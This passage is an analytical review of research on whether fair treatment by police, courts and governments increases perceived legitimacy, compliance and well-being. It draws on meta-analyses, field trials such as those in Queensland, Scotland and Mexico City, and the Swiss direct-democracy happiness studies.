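Researchers on both sides mostly agree that the likelihood of punishment matters more than its severity. The simple model doesn't predict this, because doubling the chance of a fine raises its expected cost as much as doubling the fine does. But an arrest or a court date is unpleasant in itself. Suppose the driver has a 5% chance of being stopped and fined $100, and would pay another $200 to avoid the embarrassment of the stop. Speeding then costs her $15 on average. Doubling the chance of a stop raises this to $30, while doubling the fine raises it only to $20.

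The severity of punishment also can't matter much to people who don't expect to be caught. Paternoster and Iovanni, in *The Deterrent Effect of Perceived Severity*, discuss a survey by Grasmick and Bryjak that found some support for this. People who expected severe punishment reported fewer past offences, but only if they also thought punishment was likely. However, the survey compared people's current beliefs with their past offences, so the offences may have produced the beliefs. Somebody who has shoplifted for years without being caught will probably conclude that the risk is low.

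*Legitimacy versus morality*, a study of why people in China obey the law, found that the perceived severity of punishment predicted compliance with all four groups of laws it examined. The perceived risk of arrest had no significant effect, and the influence of legitimacy varied from one group of laws to another.

### What the pooled studies add

Many studies support the first step in Tyler's explanation, that people see authorities as legitimate when they think those authorities are fair. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of procedural justice and legitimacy in policing* (Chan, Bradford and Stott, 2023) combined 123 studies of about 201,000 people. Those who thought the police were fair tended to see them as legitimate, especially among young people and in more developed countries.

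Chan and colleagues also tested the relational view. In Lind and Tyler's original group-value model, fair treatment should matter more to people who identify strongly with the group that the police represent, but Chan and colleagues did not find this. Their results fit a later version better, in which fair treatment leads people to identify with the group, and people who identify with it accept its authorities. But most of this research measured fairness, identity and legitimacy with questionnaires, so which came first is partly an assumption.

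The second step, from legitimacy to compliance, is much weaker. Walters and Bolger (2018), in *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law*, combined 64 studies with 95 separate samples. They counted both reported or recorded offences and stated intentions to obey as compliance. The average correlations were:

| | All samples | Samples from longitudinal studies |
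|---|---|---|
| Fairness and legitimacy | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Legitimacy and compliance | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Fairness and compliance | 0.10 | 0.06 |

In the longitudinal studies, which collected data at more than one time, legitimacy still predicted compliance, but fairness no longer did once the researchers controlled for legitimacy. This is what Tyler's theory predicts if fairness affects compliance only through legitimacy. However, there were only 12 longitudinal samples, and only five of them measured fairness, legitimacy and compliance together.

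Even if both steps are causal, the combined effect is small. In the longitudinal samples, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived fairness went with a rise of 0.32 standard deviations in legitimacy, and a rise of one standard deviation in legitimacy went with a rise of about 0.22 standard deviations in compliance. Multiplying these gives a combined effect of about 0.07 standard deviations. If a person with average views came to think the police fairer than 84% of people do, she would go from being more law-abiding than 50% of people to being more law-abiding than about 53%.

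Tyler argues that deterrence has a small influence, based partly on MacCoun's finding that people's estimates of the risk of punishment explained only about 5% of the variation in drug use. But legitimacy also has a small influence by that standard. Its correlation of 0.14 with compliance means that it explains about 2% of the variation, and the longitudinal correlation of 0.23 means about 5%. This comparison is rough because the studies cover different offences, and surveys that measure both influences in the same people are a better guide to which is larger. Still, the comparison suggests that neither influence explains most of the difference between people who break the law and people who don't.

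The correlation between legitimacy and compliance also varied by country. In 27 national samples from a 2010 European survey, which Walters and Bolger included in their averages, it ranged from −0.01 in Ukraine to 0.17 in Ireland and Spain.

A newer study, *Why do people cooperate with the police and criminal courts?* (2026), used national surveys from 30 countries in and beyond Europe. In most of them, fairness and legitimacy explained people's cooperation with the police better than fear of crime and perceived police effectiveness did. Fairness was consistently the best predictor of legitimacy, and it mattered most where people generally regarded the police as fair. Perhaps people elsewhere dismiss a fair officer as an exception.

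This is good evidence that Tyler's account of cooperation applies outside the United States. But the rival explanation was that people help the police when they want protection and expect the police to provide it, so this doesn't test legitimacy against deterrence. A person could cooperate with the police for the reasons Tyler gives and still obey the speed limit only because of speed cameras.

### Does fairness come first?

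Suppose the same curt officer stops two drivers, Fiona and Greg. Fiona's parents taught her to respect the police, and she assumes the officer is busy. Greg's brother once spent a night in a cell for no good reason, and he thinks the officer is treating him with contempt. Fiona will rate the stop as fairer, see the police as more legitimate and probably break fewer laws. Perceived fairness, legitimacy and obedience will therefore be correlated, even though the officer treated both drivers the same way and changed neither one's mind.

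In an exchange with Tyler in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science* (2017), the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep accepted that perceived fairness is correlated with legitimacy and that legitimacy is usually correlated with compliance. But they argued that nobody had shown that police forces could increase legitimacy or compliance by treating people more fairly.

There is some direct evidence that seeing the law as legitimate can lead people to think the authorities are fair, rather than the reverse. Walters and Bolger describe an earlier study by Walters of young men with long histories of delinquency. Men who saw the law as more legitimate at 18 thought the authorities fairer at 19, but thinking the authorities fair at 18 did not predict seeing the law as legitimate at 19. These men may have had so many dealings with the police that another year made little difference, so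 the result may not apply to someone whose first encounter with the police is a speeding ticket. In a New York survey that interviewed people twice, however, Tyler reports that fair experiences with the police raised legitimacy and unfair ones lowered it, even after allowing for people's earlier views.

Reverse causation is also a problem when researchers watch police encounters instead of asking people about them. Tyler cites observations in Indiana and Florida in which people became more likely to resist as officers used more coercion. He takes this as evidence against relying on force, but officers presumably use more force on people who already look likely to resist.

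Thacher (2019), in *The Limits of Procedural Justice*, adds that surveys may not measure fair procedure separately from fair results. One influential study measured fair procedure by asking whether the police "treat everyone in your community equally", and fair results by asking whether minorities get worse service. People could easily hear these as the same question. Thacher also cites a study in which researchers reviewed video of real encounters and found that how fairly the officers behaved influenced trust much less than the outcome did. So even if feeling fairly treated builds trust, training officers to be fairer might not increase trust much.

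In reply, Tyler pointed to psychology experiments and management research, which offer more evidence about causes. He thought this evidence made it likely that police forces could train officers to act more fairly and that the public would notice. That inference is reasonable, though the management findings may not carry over to policing, because an employee deals with the same boss every week, whereas a driver may never see the officer again. Nagin and Telep answered that Tyler had agreed with their main conclusion that direct evidence from policing was scarce, and that they differed mostly over how plainly researchers should say this to policymakers.

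Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, raise a more fundamental objection than the lack of experiments. They argue that people form their views of the police over a lifetime, from family, neighbourhood and history, so one courteous stop is unlikely to change them much. This seems right about a single stop, but it is less convincing against a reform that lasts twenty years, because by then fair treatment would be part of the history that people learn from.

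They also doubt that fair treatment will reduce crimes such as robbery and assault, since most people consider these wrong whatever they think of the police. If so, legitimacy can have more influence on behaviour that people don't consider immoral, such as parking on a yellow line.

### Imaginary traffic stops

Random assignment would rule out differences like the one between Fiona and Greg. The cheapest way to use it is with a *vignette*, a short description of an encounter that the researcher varies at random between readers.

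However, the description may have changed more than the fairness of the treatment. A reader who learns that an officer was rude may also infer that the stop took place in a poor neighbourhood, or that the driver had done something serious. These guesses could affect her answers as much as the rudeness does. Researchers can check for this with a *placebo test*, in which they ask readers about something that fair treatment should not affect. If rudeness changes those answers too, readers have probably inferred other things about the stop.

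In *Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance*, Nivette and van der Vegt (2025) ran an experiment with 2,003 American adults, using twelve written versions of a traffic stop and an analysis specified in advance. Better treatment by the police was associated with higher legitimacy but made no significant difference to compliance. Placebo tests and participants' explanations of their answers in their own words both revealed problems that weakened the case that fairness was the cause, even of the difference in legitimacy.

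This is a serious problem for vignette studies in general, because many report the difference between versions without checking what else readers imagined. The lack of an effect on compliance is less damaging to Tyler's theory, because people reading about a stop can only say what they would do, and most might say they would obey any officer, however rude. His theory is also mainly about what people do later, when no officer is there. Trials with real officers can test that more directly.

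### What obedience says about wanting a fair procedure

Suppose a city starts giving people a short hearing before it fines them, and the share who pay rises from 70% to 80%. They may have come to see the city as legitimate. But the hearing may also have convinced them that the city knows where they live and will collect the money, or a clerk may have explained how to pay online. People could pay more often for any of these reasons even if they thought the hearing was a waste of time.

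People can also care about a procedure when they have nothing to comply with. Traffic courts in Chicago once commonly dismissed the case of anyone who turned up, on the theory that coming to court was punishment enough. Tyler interviewed people who had left with no fine and no record, and found that they were angry because they had wanted to present their evidence and get a decision. This is better evidence that people value a procedure than any of the correlations with compliance, because these people had already got the most favourable result. However, some may have wanted a judge to declare them innocent, which is also a result, or may have resented the wasted trip. A study of compliance with court orders would have missed their anger because they had no fine to pay.

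People who obey may do so reluctantly. Tyler and Yuen Huo interviewed 1,656 residents of Oakland and Los Angeles about a recent experience with the police or courts. Whether people did as the authority told them depended about equally on how fair the procedure was and how favourable the result was, but whether they accepted the decision willingly depended almost entirely on fairness. These are only ratings, but they suggest that people's behaviour alone may reveal little of what they think about how an authority treated them.

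Thacher, drawing on the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, also argues that acting within the law is different from obeying it. Most people who have never robbed a shop did not refrain out of deference to the police, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether they think the police are fair, or whether police fairness matters to them.

Nagin and Telep say that fair treatment by the police has social value regardless of its effect on crime. A police chief could share all their doubts about whether it makes people more likely to obey the law and still tell officers to let drivers explain themselves.

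## What field trials of fair treatment by police and courts found

If Tyler is right that fair treatment makes people see the police as legitimate and therefore obey the law, a police force that starts treating people more fairly should see the effects. Researchers have tested this by persuading police forces and other agencies to change how they treat some people, chosen at random, and not others. The main trials differ in what the researchers assigned at random and in what officials did differently:

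| Trial | Assigned at random | What officials did differently |
|---|---|---|
| Queensland, Australia | 60 roadblocks | Followed a longer script for breath tests |
| Scotland | 20 road policing units | Added set messages to traffic stops and handed out a leaflet |
| Three US cities | 120 high-crime streets and 28 officers | Took a 40-hour course in fair treatment |
| Mexico City | 1,854 officers | Took a course in fair treatment |
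| Child support in five US states | 5,628 parents | Gave parents a case manager instead of sending them to court |

### A longer script at the roadside

Police in Queensland stop drivers at roadblocks for a breath test that normally takes less than 20 seconds. In 2009 and 2010, Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues had officers at 30 of 60 roadblocks follow a longer script (*Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, 2012). According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of evaluated programmes, these officers told drivers the stop was random, explained why they worried about drunk driving, asked for suggestions about policing, and thanked drivers for their time and for obeying a traffic rule.

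Drivers who heard the longer script were more satisfied with the police by 0.18 standard deviations, which means the average driver in this group was more satisfied than about 57% of those who heard the shorter one. Neither the script nor any suggestion a driver makes about policing can change the test result, and any driver who passes is free to go. This is real-world evidence that people care how an official treats them even when it makes no difference to the result, though they don't seem to care very much at a roadblock.

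The other results are harder to interpret. More drivers in the scripted group said that the stop had changed their views of the police (17.4% against 12.5%), but drivers weren't asked whether their views had improved, so an annoyed driver could also have said yes. The scripted group also reported slightly more compliance, by 0.07 standard deviations. Compliance here only meant doing what the officer told them during the stop, so the result is little evidence of whether they would drive sober later.

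Only 13% of the 21,000 drivers who got a questionnaire sent it back, and the share was slightly lower in the scripted group. If some drivers threw the questionnaire away because the longer stop irritated them, the script would look better than it was. A later analysis found that the results would still hold with a moderate bias of this kind.

### What went wrong in Scotland

The Scottish police tried something similar during a road safety campaign in the winter of 2013–14. MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, matched the country's 20 road policing units in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to change its practice. Officers in the chosen units were supposed to convey certain messages about fairness in their own words during each stop and give the driver a leaflet.

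During the campaign, drivers' ratings of fairness and their satisfaction with the stop improved in the units that carried on as usual, but not in the units that used the new messages. The new messages had no significant effect on general trust in the police or on legitimacy.

The result may have differed partly because there was less to improve. Scottish officers cannot give breath tests at random, so they already had to explain why they had stopped someone, and many took care to put drivers at ease. At least 80% of drivers gave positive answers to every question about the stop. This would explain why the messages failed to help, but it would not explain why they might have done harm.

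For *Where did it all go wrong?*, MacQueen and Bradford (2016) interviewed 55 officers from the units that were supposed to use the messages. The instructions had lost detail as they passed down the ranks. Officers in nine of the ten units understood that they had to read out a script, and those in the tenth had never heard of the messages. Some officers refused to use the script, and others tried it and gave up, including one who said he "lasted a week" while people looked at him and laughed.

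Many officers also felt insulted. Some thought senior managers had imposed the script because they believed officers didn't know how to talk to people. Eight regional forces had merged into one a few months earlier, and officers complained that managers now counted the tickets they issued but not the warnings. The researchers had consulted many officers about the design, but a member of one group dismissed the officers who had helped with the questionnaire as "pen pushers that have never seen the light of day".

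So the officers reacted much as the relational view predicts people will when an authority gives them orders without listening or explaining why. They may have passed some of their resentment on to drivers. However, the merger affected every unit in Scotland, so it can explain the difference between the two groups only in combination with the script. MacQueen and Bradford also didn't interview officers from the units that carried on as usual, who may have been just as discontented.

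The harm could be due to chance. Only 816 drivers returned a questionnaire, 39% of them from two of the comparison units, and the differences in fairness and satisfaction were significant only at the 10% level. The trial is good evidence that a police force can't make drivers feel more fairly treated just by telling officers what to say. But many drivers probably never got the fair treatment, so the trial is weak evidence that they dislike it.

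### Can one encounter change what people think of the police?

In a trial in Adana, Turkey, drivers who got a fairer traffic stop thought more highly of that stop, but their general view of the police hardly changed. This supports Nagin and Telep's doubts about what a single courteous stop can achieve.

A 2013 systematic review by Mazerolle and colleagues pooled evaluations of police programmes that used fair dialogue or aimed to increase legitimacy, and found something similar. People became more satisfied with the police and rated them as fairer. Legitimacy was the only direct outcome that did not show a statistically significant improvement. The programmes ranged from community policing to meetings between offenders and victims, so the review doesn't show what having a say contributes on its own.

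*A field experiment on community policing and police legitimacy* (Peyton, Sierra-Arévalo and Rand, 2019) is a notable exception. Officers in New Haven, Connecticut, visited randomly chosen people at home for a short, friendly conversation. Three weeks later, these people still saw the police as more legitimate than people who had not been visited did. Perhaps a visit from an officer when nothing is wrong is surprising enough to change people's minds. People might also find it easier to like an officer who isn't there to enforce anything, in which case the result may not apply to traffic stops.

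### Forty hours of training

The most informative police trial, reported in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022), took place in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. The researchers picked 40 *hot spots* (single blocks with a lot of crime) in each city and randomly assigned half to officers trained in fair treatment and the rest to other officers. They also paired 28 officers by background and experience and randomly chose one from each pair for training.

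The 14 trained officers took a five-day course on voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives, which included role-playing encounters. The other 14 had half a day on patrol tactics. For the next nine months, trained observers rode along on 129 shifts and scored how officers treated people, without knowing which group an officer belonged to. Interviewers questioned residents before and after.

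| | Difference with trained officers | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Gave people voice (observers' score) | +0.39 standard deviations | Yes |
| Fair treatment overall (observers' score) | +0.39 standard deviations | Yes |
| Disrespect (observers' score) | −0.51 standard deviations | Yes |
| Arrests | More than 60% fewer | Yes |
| Residents think police harass people on their block | −0.47 standard deviations | Yes |
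| Residents think police use too much force there | −0.34 standard deviations | Borderline |
| Residents' rating of police fairness | +0.10 standard deviations | No |
| Legitimacy of police on the block | −0.11 standard deviations | No |
| Legitimacy of police in the city | +0.11 standard deviations | No |
| Recorded crime | 14% lower | Yes |
| Calls from the public about crime | 9% lower | No |

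The result for force is borderline because Weisburd and colleagues used a one-sided test, which counts only a change in the expected direction. With the two-sided test they used for crime, the result would narrowly miss significance.

The top of the table shows that a police force can train officers to behave more fairly, which resolves one of the doubts about Tyler's theory. But the rest of the table doesn't fit his explanation, because crime was lower even though residents didn't rate the police as fairer or more legitimate. Weisburd and colleagues accept that their findings don't support this part of the theory.

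One possible reason is that residents had little chance to notice the change. Trained officers did only about half of the policing in their hot spots (61% in Houston), and ordinary patrols still answered emergency calls. The interviewers also questioned a sample of residents, many of whom may never have met a trained officer, so the survey could have missed a change of opinion among the people those officers stopped.

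The survey was also too imprecise to rule out a useful improvement. Going by the published statistics, the margin of error for residents' ratings was about 0.36 standard deviations either way. Even if residents had noticed the full 0.39 improvement that the observers saw, Walters and Bolger's pooled figures suggest that legitimacy would have risen by only about 0.12 standard deviations (0.39 × 0.32). The trial would probably have missed a change that small, so it doesn't refute the claim that fair treatment increases legitimacy.

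But by the same arithmetic, a rise of 0.12 standard deviations in legitimacy would raise obedience by only about 0.03, which seems too small to explain a 14% fall in crime. If the fall is real, it probably has another cause. For example, residents who feel less harassed might tell officers more about what is going on.

The fall in recorded crime may also partly reflect officers writing fewer reports, since those who make fewer arrests may have fewer to write. Weisburd and colleagues reply that the fall was larger than average in Cambridge, where officers made few arrests in either group. This is a reasonable reply, but the difference between the cities was not statistically significant. Calls from the public don't depend on officers' reports, but they fell less, and that fall could be due to chance.

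The small number of officers is a more serious problem. Tucson had four trained officers and four others. If one of the trained officers happened to be unusually good at calming people down, he would reduce arrests and perhaps crime across many of the 20 hot spots for trained officers, and this would look like an effect of the course. Adding more hot spots wouldn't help, because the same four officers would patrol them. The analysis of how officers behaved allows for differences between officers, but the analysis of crime treats each hot spot as a separate test. The 14% figure is therefore less certain than its significance level suggests.

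The two groups also had different instructions. The trained officers were told to build trust as well as reduce crime, while the others were told to concentrate on crime. Some of the drop in arrests may have come from telling the trained officers that arrests were not the only aim.

### Training on a larger scale

In a much larger trial in Mexico City, Canales, Santini and colleagues (2025, *Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors*) randomly selected 966 of 1,854 officers and managers for training. They measured officers' behaviour with *mystery shoppers*, who pose as members of the public and record how they are treated. Training improved every measure of fair treatment, in both officers' beliefs and their behaviour.

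With this many officers, a few unusual individuals can't explain the result. Training changed behaviour less among officers who patrolled dangerous areas, where fair treatment may matter most. It worked better when officers' managers had also taken the course, which fits what happened in Scotland, where managers passed on a garbled version of the idea. But Canales and colleagues tested whether police can learn to behave fairly, and mystery shoppers can't show whether real citizens then trust the police more or commit fewer crimes.

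In an earlier trial in Seattle, police supervisors met with randomly chosen officers to discuss a recent incident and let them explain what they had done. Emily Owens and colleagues reported in 2018 that these officers were then less likely to end an incident with an arrest.

Chicago trained about 8,500 officers in stages, but not as a randomized trial. In 2020, George Wood, Tyler and Andrew Papachristos compared officers who had taken the one-day course with those still waiting for it, and reported that it reduced complaints by 10% and the use of force by 6%. They then reanalysed the data with two econometricians and found no clear effect on complaints and weaker evidence of an effect on force. Chicago's results are therefore much less persuasive than Mexico City's, even though Chicago trained more officers.

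### Courts and child support

In Canberra in the late 1990s, Lawrence Sherman, Heather Strang and colleagues randomly assigned drunk drivers to either court or a conference, where offenders and people close to them discussed the offence and agreed on how to make amends. Offenders tended to think the conferences were fairer, but the conferences did not reduce drunk driving.

A more recent American trial replaced court hearings for parents who had fallen behind on child support. Child support agencies can ask a court to hold these parents in contempt, which can end in jail. Six agencies in five states tried an alternative, Procedural Justice-Informed Alternatives to Contempt. Specially trained case managers contacted both parents, listened to their concerns, explained the process and looked for ways to deal with whatever was preventing payment (Skemer, Hausler and colleagues, 2022, *A Comparison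 of Approaches Informed by Procedural Justice and Traditional Enforcement*).

The research organization MDRC randomly assigned parents to a case manager or to the usual contempt process. Skemer (2023), in *Testing a New Approach to Addressing Nonpayment of Child Support*, reports what happened to 5,628 of them in the first year:

| | Case manager | Usual process |
|---|---|---|
| Agency began contempt proceedings | 20.9% | 80.0% |
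| Share of child support paid | 24.8% | 27.1% |
| Months with any payment | 25.1% | 25.9% |
| Average total paid | $1,156 | $1,315 |

The programme was supposed to increase payments, but families received about 12% less money on average. This counts against the idea that fair treatment makes people comply, at least when compliance costs them money.

Fair treatment may have made up for most of the lost threat of jail. Contempt proceedings fell by 59 percentage points, mostly because case managers were supposed to avoid them, and deterrence theory would predict a large fall in payments as a result. But it is at least as likely that neither fair treatment nor the threat of jail mattered much, because many parents had no money. Just over half had a formal job in the year before the trial, and the parents owed an average of $26,000. To tell which explanation is right, the agencies would have needed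 a third group of parents with neither a case manager nor the threat of court.

MDRC's *Who Benefits Most from Procedural Justice-Informed Alternatives to Contempt* gives some support to the second reading. The programme seemed to work best for parents with higher earnings and some recent payments. People who can afford to pay are more able to respond to how an agency treats them.

Parents' views are perhaps more relevant to whether people value a say for its own sake. In interviews, parents with a case manager described better treatment than those in the usual process did, but their overall opinion of the child support system remained negative. Many felt their case manager had listened to them, but not that the agency had considered their finances when it set the payments. These parents seem to have appreciated being listened to, but it didn't reconcile them to a sum they couldn't afford.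 We can't tell from the interviews how common this reaction was among the thousands of parents in the trial.

### Which part of fair treatment matters?

None of these trials changed voice alone. The Queensland script combined it with an explanation, a reassurance and thanks. Weisburd's observers scored each element and found that voice, neutrality and respect all improved. Any of these elements could have produced the effects, or they might work only together.

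In some trials, people also got better results. Trained officers in the three US cities made far fewer arrests, and someone who sees fewer neighbours arrested may report less harassment even if the officers are no more polite. The case managers helped some parents to recover a suspended driving licence or have part of their debt forgiven. Either change would please someone who cared only about results. The Queensland trial is the better test in this respect because the script didn't affect who passed the breath test.

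But even in Queensland, the officers who followed the script spent longer with each driver. No comparison group had an equally long and friendly conversation about something unrelated, so drivers may simply have liked the attention. A later analysis of the same trial suggests that these stops have a best length, beyond which the benefit shrinks.

Researchers could test voice on its own by having every officer follow the same polite script and randomly choosing which officers also ask for the driver's opinion, but they would need a large number of drivers. If a quarter of the Queensland effect, or 0.045 standard deviations, came from being asked, they would need replies from roughly 8,000 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, or more if drivers at the same roadblock tend to give similar answers. At Queensland's response rate, the police would have to stop about 120,000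 people.

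## Do voting rights make people happier? The Swiss dispute

Swiss citizens have power over their laws, unlike a driver who offers her opinion at a roadblock and has no power over the result. They can force a public vote on a new law (a *referendum*) or propose a law and put it to a public vote (an *initiative*). All 26 cantons, Switzerland's states, allow both, but some make them much easier to use. If people value taking part in decisions for its own sake, citizens with stronger rights should be more satisfied with their lives than any improvement in government can explain.

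Frey and Stutzer scored each canton's voting rights from 1 (weak) to 6 (strong). The score depends on how many signatures citizens need to force a vote, how long they have to collect them, and how large new spending must be before they can challenge it. Geneva scored lowest, at 1.75, and Basel-Land highest, at 5.69. Cantons make a good test because they share a national government but control much of their own schooling, health care and policing, so their citizens vote on important issues.

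Contented people may have voted themselves more rights. Frey and Stutzer (1999) counter, in *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, that the rights mostly date from political struggles in the nineteenth century, and that the ranking of the cantons changed little between 1970 and 1996. People's contentment in the 1990s is therefore unlikely to have produced the rights, but an old difference in culture could have produced both.

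### Crediting a quarter of a point to procedure

Citizens with strong rights may be happier just because their politicians do more of what people want. This is why Frey and Stutzer compared them with resident foreigners, then 18.5% of the population, who generally couldn't vote but used the same schools, roads and hospitals. More than 6,000 residents had rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10 in a survey about poverty, carried out between 1992 and 1994. The averages were:

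| | Weak rights (index below 4) | Strong rights (4 or above) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss citizens | 8.18 | 8.40 | 0.23 |
| Foreigners | 7.63 | 7.60 | −0.02 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Citizens were 0.55 points more satisfied than foreigners where voting rights were weak, and 0.80 points more where they were strong. Frey and Stutzer attribute the extra 0.25 points to having a say, apart from the results. The margin of error is about 0.26 points either way, so the true figure could be from about zero to half a point.

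They then adjusted for age, health, income, employment, the canton's main language and other differences. Each extra point on the index raised the share of citizens who gave the top score of 10 by 3.3 percentage points. The increase for foreigners was 2.3 percentage points smaller, so Frey and Stutzer attribute 2.3 points to procedure and the other 1.0 to better results. Geneva and Basel-Land are 3.94 index points apart, so procedure would account for a difference of about 9.1 percentage points (3.94 × 2.3). By comparison, people in the highest income group were 6.5 percentage points more likely to give the top score than people in the lowest.

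This would be a very large effect. But the estimate of 2.3 is about as imprecise as the estimate of 0.25, and the data are compatible with procedure accounting for all of the 3.3 points or none of them.

### What the comparison assumes

The arithmetic works only if foreigners share equally in the results of politics. Frey and Stutzer defend this by pointing out that the national government sets almost all of the economic rules for foreigners. However, municipalities have a large influence on whether a foreigner can become Swiss. For *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (2019), Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner studied about 1,400 municipalities, where voters had typically decided on applications until court rulings forced them to leave the decision to elected officials. Naturalization rates then rose by about 60%. So direct democracy can give foreigners worse results,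 which would widen the gap even if no citizen valued the procedure. (The index covers cantonal rights, though, and a canton with strong rights need not have had harsher municipalities.)

Frey and Stutzer also assume that foreigners get nothing from the procedure itself. If foreigners like living among people who govern themselves, the 0.25 is too low. But if exclusion hurts more where citizens have more power, some of the 0.25 is harm to foreigners, not benefit to citizens.

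The gap could also depend on who becomes a citizen. Strong rights make citizenship more attractive, and the foreigners who take it up may be the most settled and contented. That would lower the average happiness of the remaining foreigners and widen the gap between them and citizens, even if nobody had become happier.

Finally, the comparison works only if the gap in satisfaction between citizens and foreigners would be the same in both groups of cantons if their rights were equal, and language makes this doubtful. The group with weak rights contains all seven cantons where most people speak French or Italian, and only two German-speaking ones, Bern and St. Gallen. All 17 cantons with strong rights are mainly German-speaking. Many foreigners at the time came from Italy, Spain or Portugal, and a Portuguese builder probably finds it easier to settle in Geneva than in a village where everyone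 speaks Swiss German. Foreigners could therefore be closer to citizens in satisfaction where rights are weak, for reasons unrelated to voting. Frey and Stutzer's adjustment for language can't remove this problem, because it shifts everyone's satisfaction in a canton by the same amount.

### The argument over language

In *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues (2008) repeated the analysis with newer data from the Swiss Household Panel, an annual survey of the same households. They found no robust relationship between direct democracy and life satisfaction once they controlled for language, and no effect within the language groups.

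Frey and Stutzer had controlled for language too, which makes this look odd at first. In the 1999 version, people in French-speaking cantons were clearly less satisfied than those in German-speaking ones, but most of the difference disappeared when the analysis included voting rights. The estimated effect of the rights hardly changed. Frey and Stutzer concluded that weak rights explained much of the lower satisfaction in French-speaking cantons.

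Frey and Stutzer controlled for the majority language of the canton, whereas Sousa-Poza and colleagues controlled for the language each person spoke at home. A German speaker in Fribourg, where most people speak French, would be counted under French in the first analysis and under German in the second. If the concern is that French and German speakers answer questions about happiness differently, the person's own language is the better control. But Sousa-Poza and colleagues also controlled for religion and used data from later years, so the difference in results may not be due to the language measure.

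In *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2011) found a correlation of 0.82 across the cantons between the share of German speakers and the strength of voting rights, which makes it hard to separate the effects of language and rights on happiness. Language accounts for about two thirds of the variation in rights (0.82² ≈ 0.67), leaving only a third for estimating the separate effect of rights. All else equal, this makes the margin of error about 75% larger than if the two were uncorrelated. A real effect could easily stop being statistically significant, so the failure to find one is only weak evidence that there is none.

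Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter analysed a 2006 survey of 5,565 people, who rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Before they took account of differences between cantons, an extra point on the index of rights went with 0.09 points more satisfaction. When they accounted for various combinations of language, religion and the canton's finances, the estimate fell close to zero, to between 0.01 and 0.03. The margins of error in these models still include effects of 0.07 or more, so the original estimate might not be far wrong.

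These challenges concern the overall effect of voting rights, not directly the gap between citizens and foreigners. They still matter for procedural utility because nearly nine in ten people in both surveys were Swiss, so if voting rights made citizens much happier, the overall effect should be visible.

In *Is It Culture or Democracy?*, Dorn, Fischer and colleagues (2007), much the same team as Sousa-Poza's, found a clearer relationship across 28 countries. People in more democratic countries were happier, even after controlling for income, language and religion. Perhaps living in a democracy matters a lot for happiness, but adding a few more referendums makes little difference. Democracies also differ from other countries in many ways that these controls leave out, such as how safe people feel from the police.

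### Holding rights and using them

Frey and Stutzer also asked whether people benefit from having political rights or from using them. They compared cantons by turnout in 45 national votes and by the number of cantonal votes between 1992 and 1994. Neither was associated with higher life satisfaction. When they held rights constant, people in cantons with more votes were, if anything, slightly less satisfied, perhaps because frequent votes reflect conflict. The estimated benefit of stronger rights for citizens remained. Frey and Stutzer therefore attribute the benefit to having the rights rather than using them.

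Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter studied people's satisfaction with the way Swiss democracy works, again rated from 0 to 10, and they credit higher ratings to the use of voting rights. After they controlled for differences between cantons, stronger rights made no clear difference to the rating, but people in cantons that held more votes tended to give higher ones. They put the effect of going from 1 vote a year to 12 at 0.4 to 0.5 points. The coefficients they print for their six models imply a lower range, from about 0.15 to 0.4, and in most of the models the effect is not clearly different from zero.

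The two findings are compatible, because neither team found that frequent votes raise life satisfaction. People can think better of a political system without being happier. The correlation between satisfaction with democracy and satisfaction with life was only 0.09, and a one-point rise in the first went with a 0.08-point rise in the second. Even if frequent votes raise satisfaction with democracy by 0.4 points, that would add only about 0.03 points to life satisfaction (0.4 × 0.08). As Stadelmann-Steffen told Swissinfo, politics is of secondary importance in most people's lives.

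She also said in that interview that the effect of direct democracy on happiness disappears when the analysis includes satisfaction with democracy. But in the published figures, the effect of voting rights on life satisfaction was still 0.09 with both kinds of satisfaction in the model. It shrank only when Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter added the characteristics of the cantons, the strongest of which was language. So their analysis mostly supports the objection Sousa-Poza and colleagues had already made.

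They also point out that the foreigners in their survey were 0.43 points less satisfied with their lives than citizens but 0.46 points more satisfied with Swiss democracy. They think this casts doubt on Frey and Stutzer's idea that foreigners miss out on something by not voting. This argument seems weak, because a foreigner may be comparing Swiss democracy with the government she left behind, and she could admire it and still wish she could vote.

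Both teams measured the use of voting rights for each canton as a whole, so somebody who never votes but lives in a canton with twelve votes a year counts as living with heavy use. Neither analysis can therefore show whether casting a vote makes a person happier. Comparing voters with non-voters wouldn't show this either, because contented people may be more likely to vote.

### When powers move to the canton

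Since 2022, researchers seem to have paid more attention to reforms than to comparisons between cantons, and there does not seem to be a newer test of whether cantonal voting rights raise life satisfaction. Studying reforms can avoid the language problem because a researcher can follow the same people before and after a change, and their language stays the same.

Flèche (2015), in *Distaste for Centralization*, studied reforms in 19 cantons between 2000 and 2012 that moved responsibility for schools, hospitals and social assistance from municipalities to the canton. Municipalities' share of local spending fell from about 49% to 45%. Citizens kept their votes, but decisions moved from municipalities of perhaps a few thousand residents to much larger cantons, where each person has less influence.

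Flèche used 84,218 interviews with 14,695 members of the Swiss Household Panel to compare how people's life satisfaction changed when their canton reformed with how it changed elsewhere over the same period. The reforms lowered life satisfaction by 0.038 points on a scale from 0 to 10, or about 3% of a standard deviation. This is less than a tenth of the difference between unemployed and employed people. The final version, *The welfare consequences of centralization* (2021), also reports a significant fall.

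The method assumes that satisfaction would have changed in the same way in all cantons without the reforms. Flèche tested this and found that income, public spending, language and other features of the cantons did not predict when they reformed. Satisfaction did not fall in the year before a reform, and when she pretended that each reform had happened three years earlier, she found no effect. These checks make her result more credible than those from comparisons between cantons.

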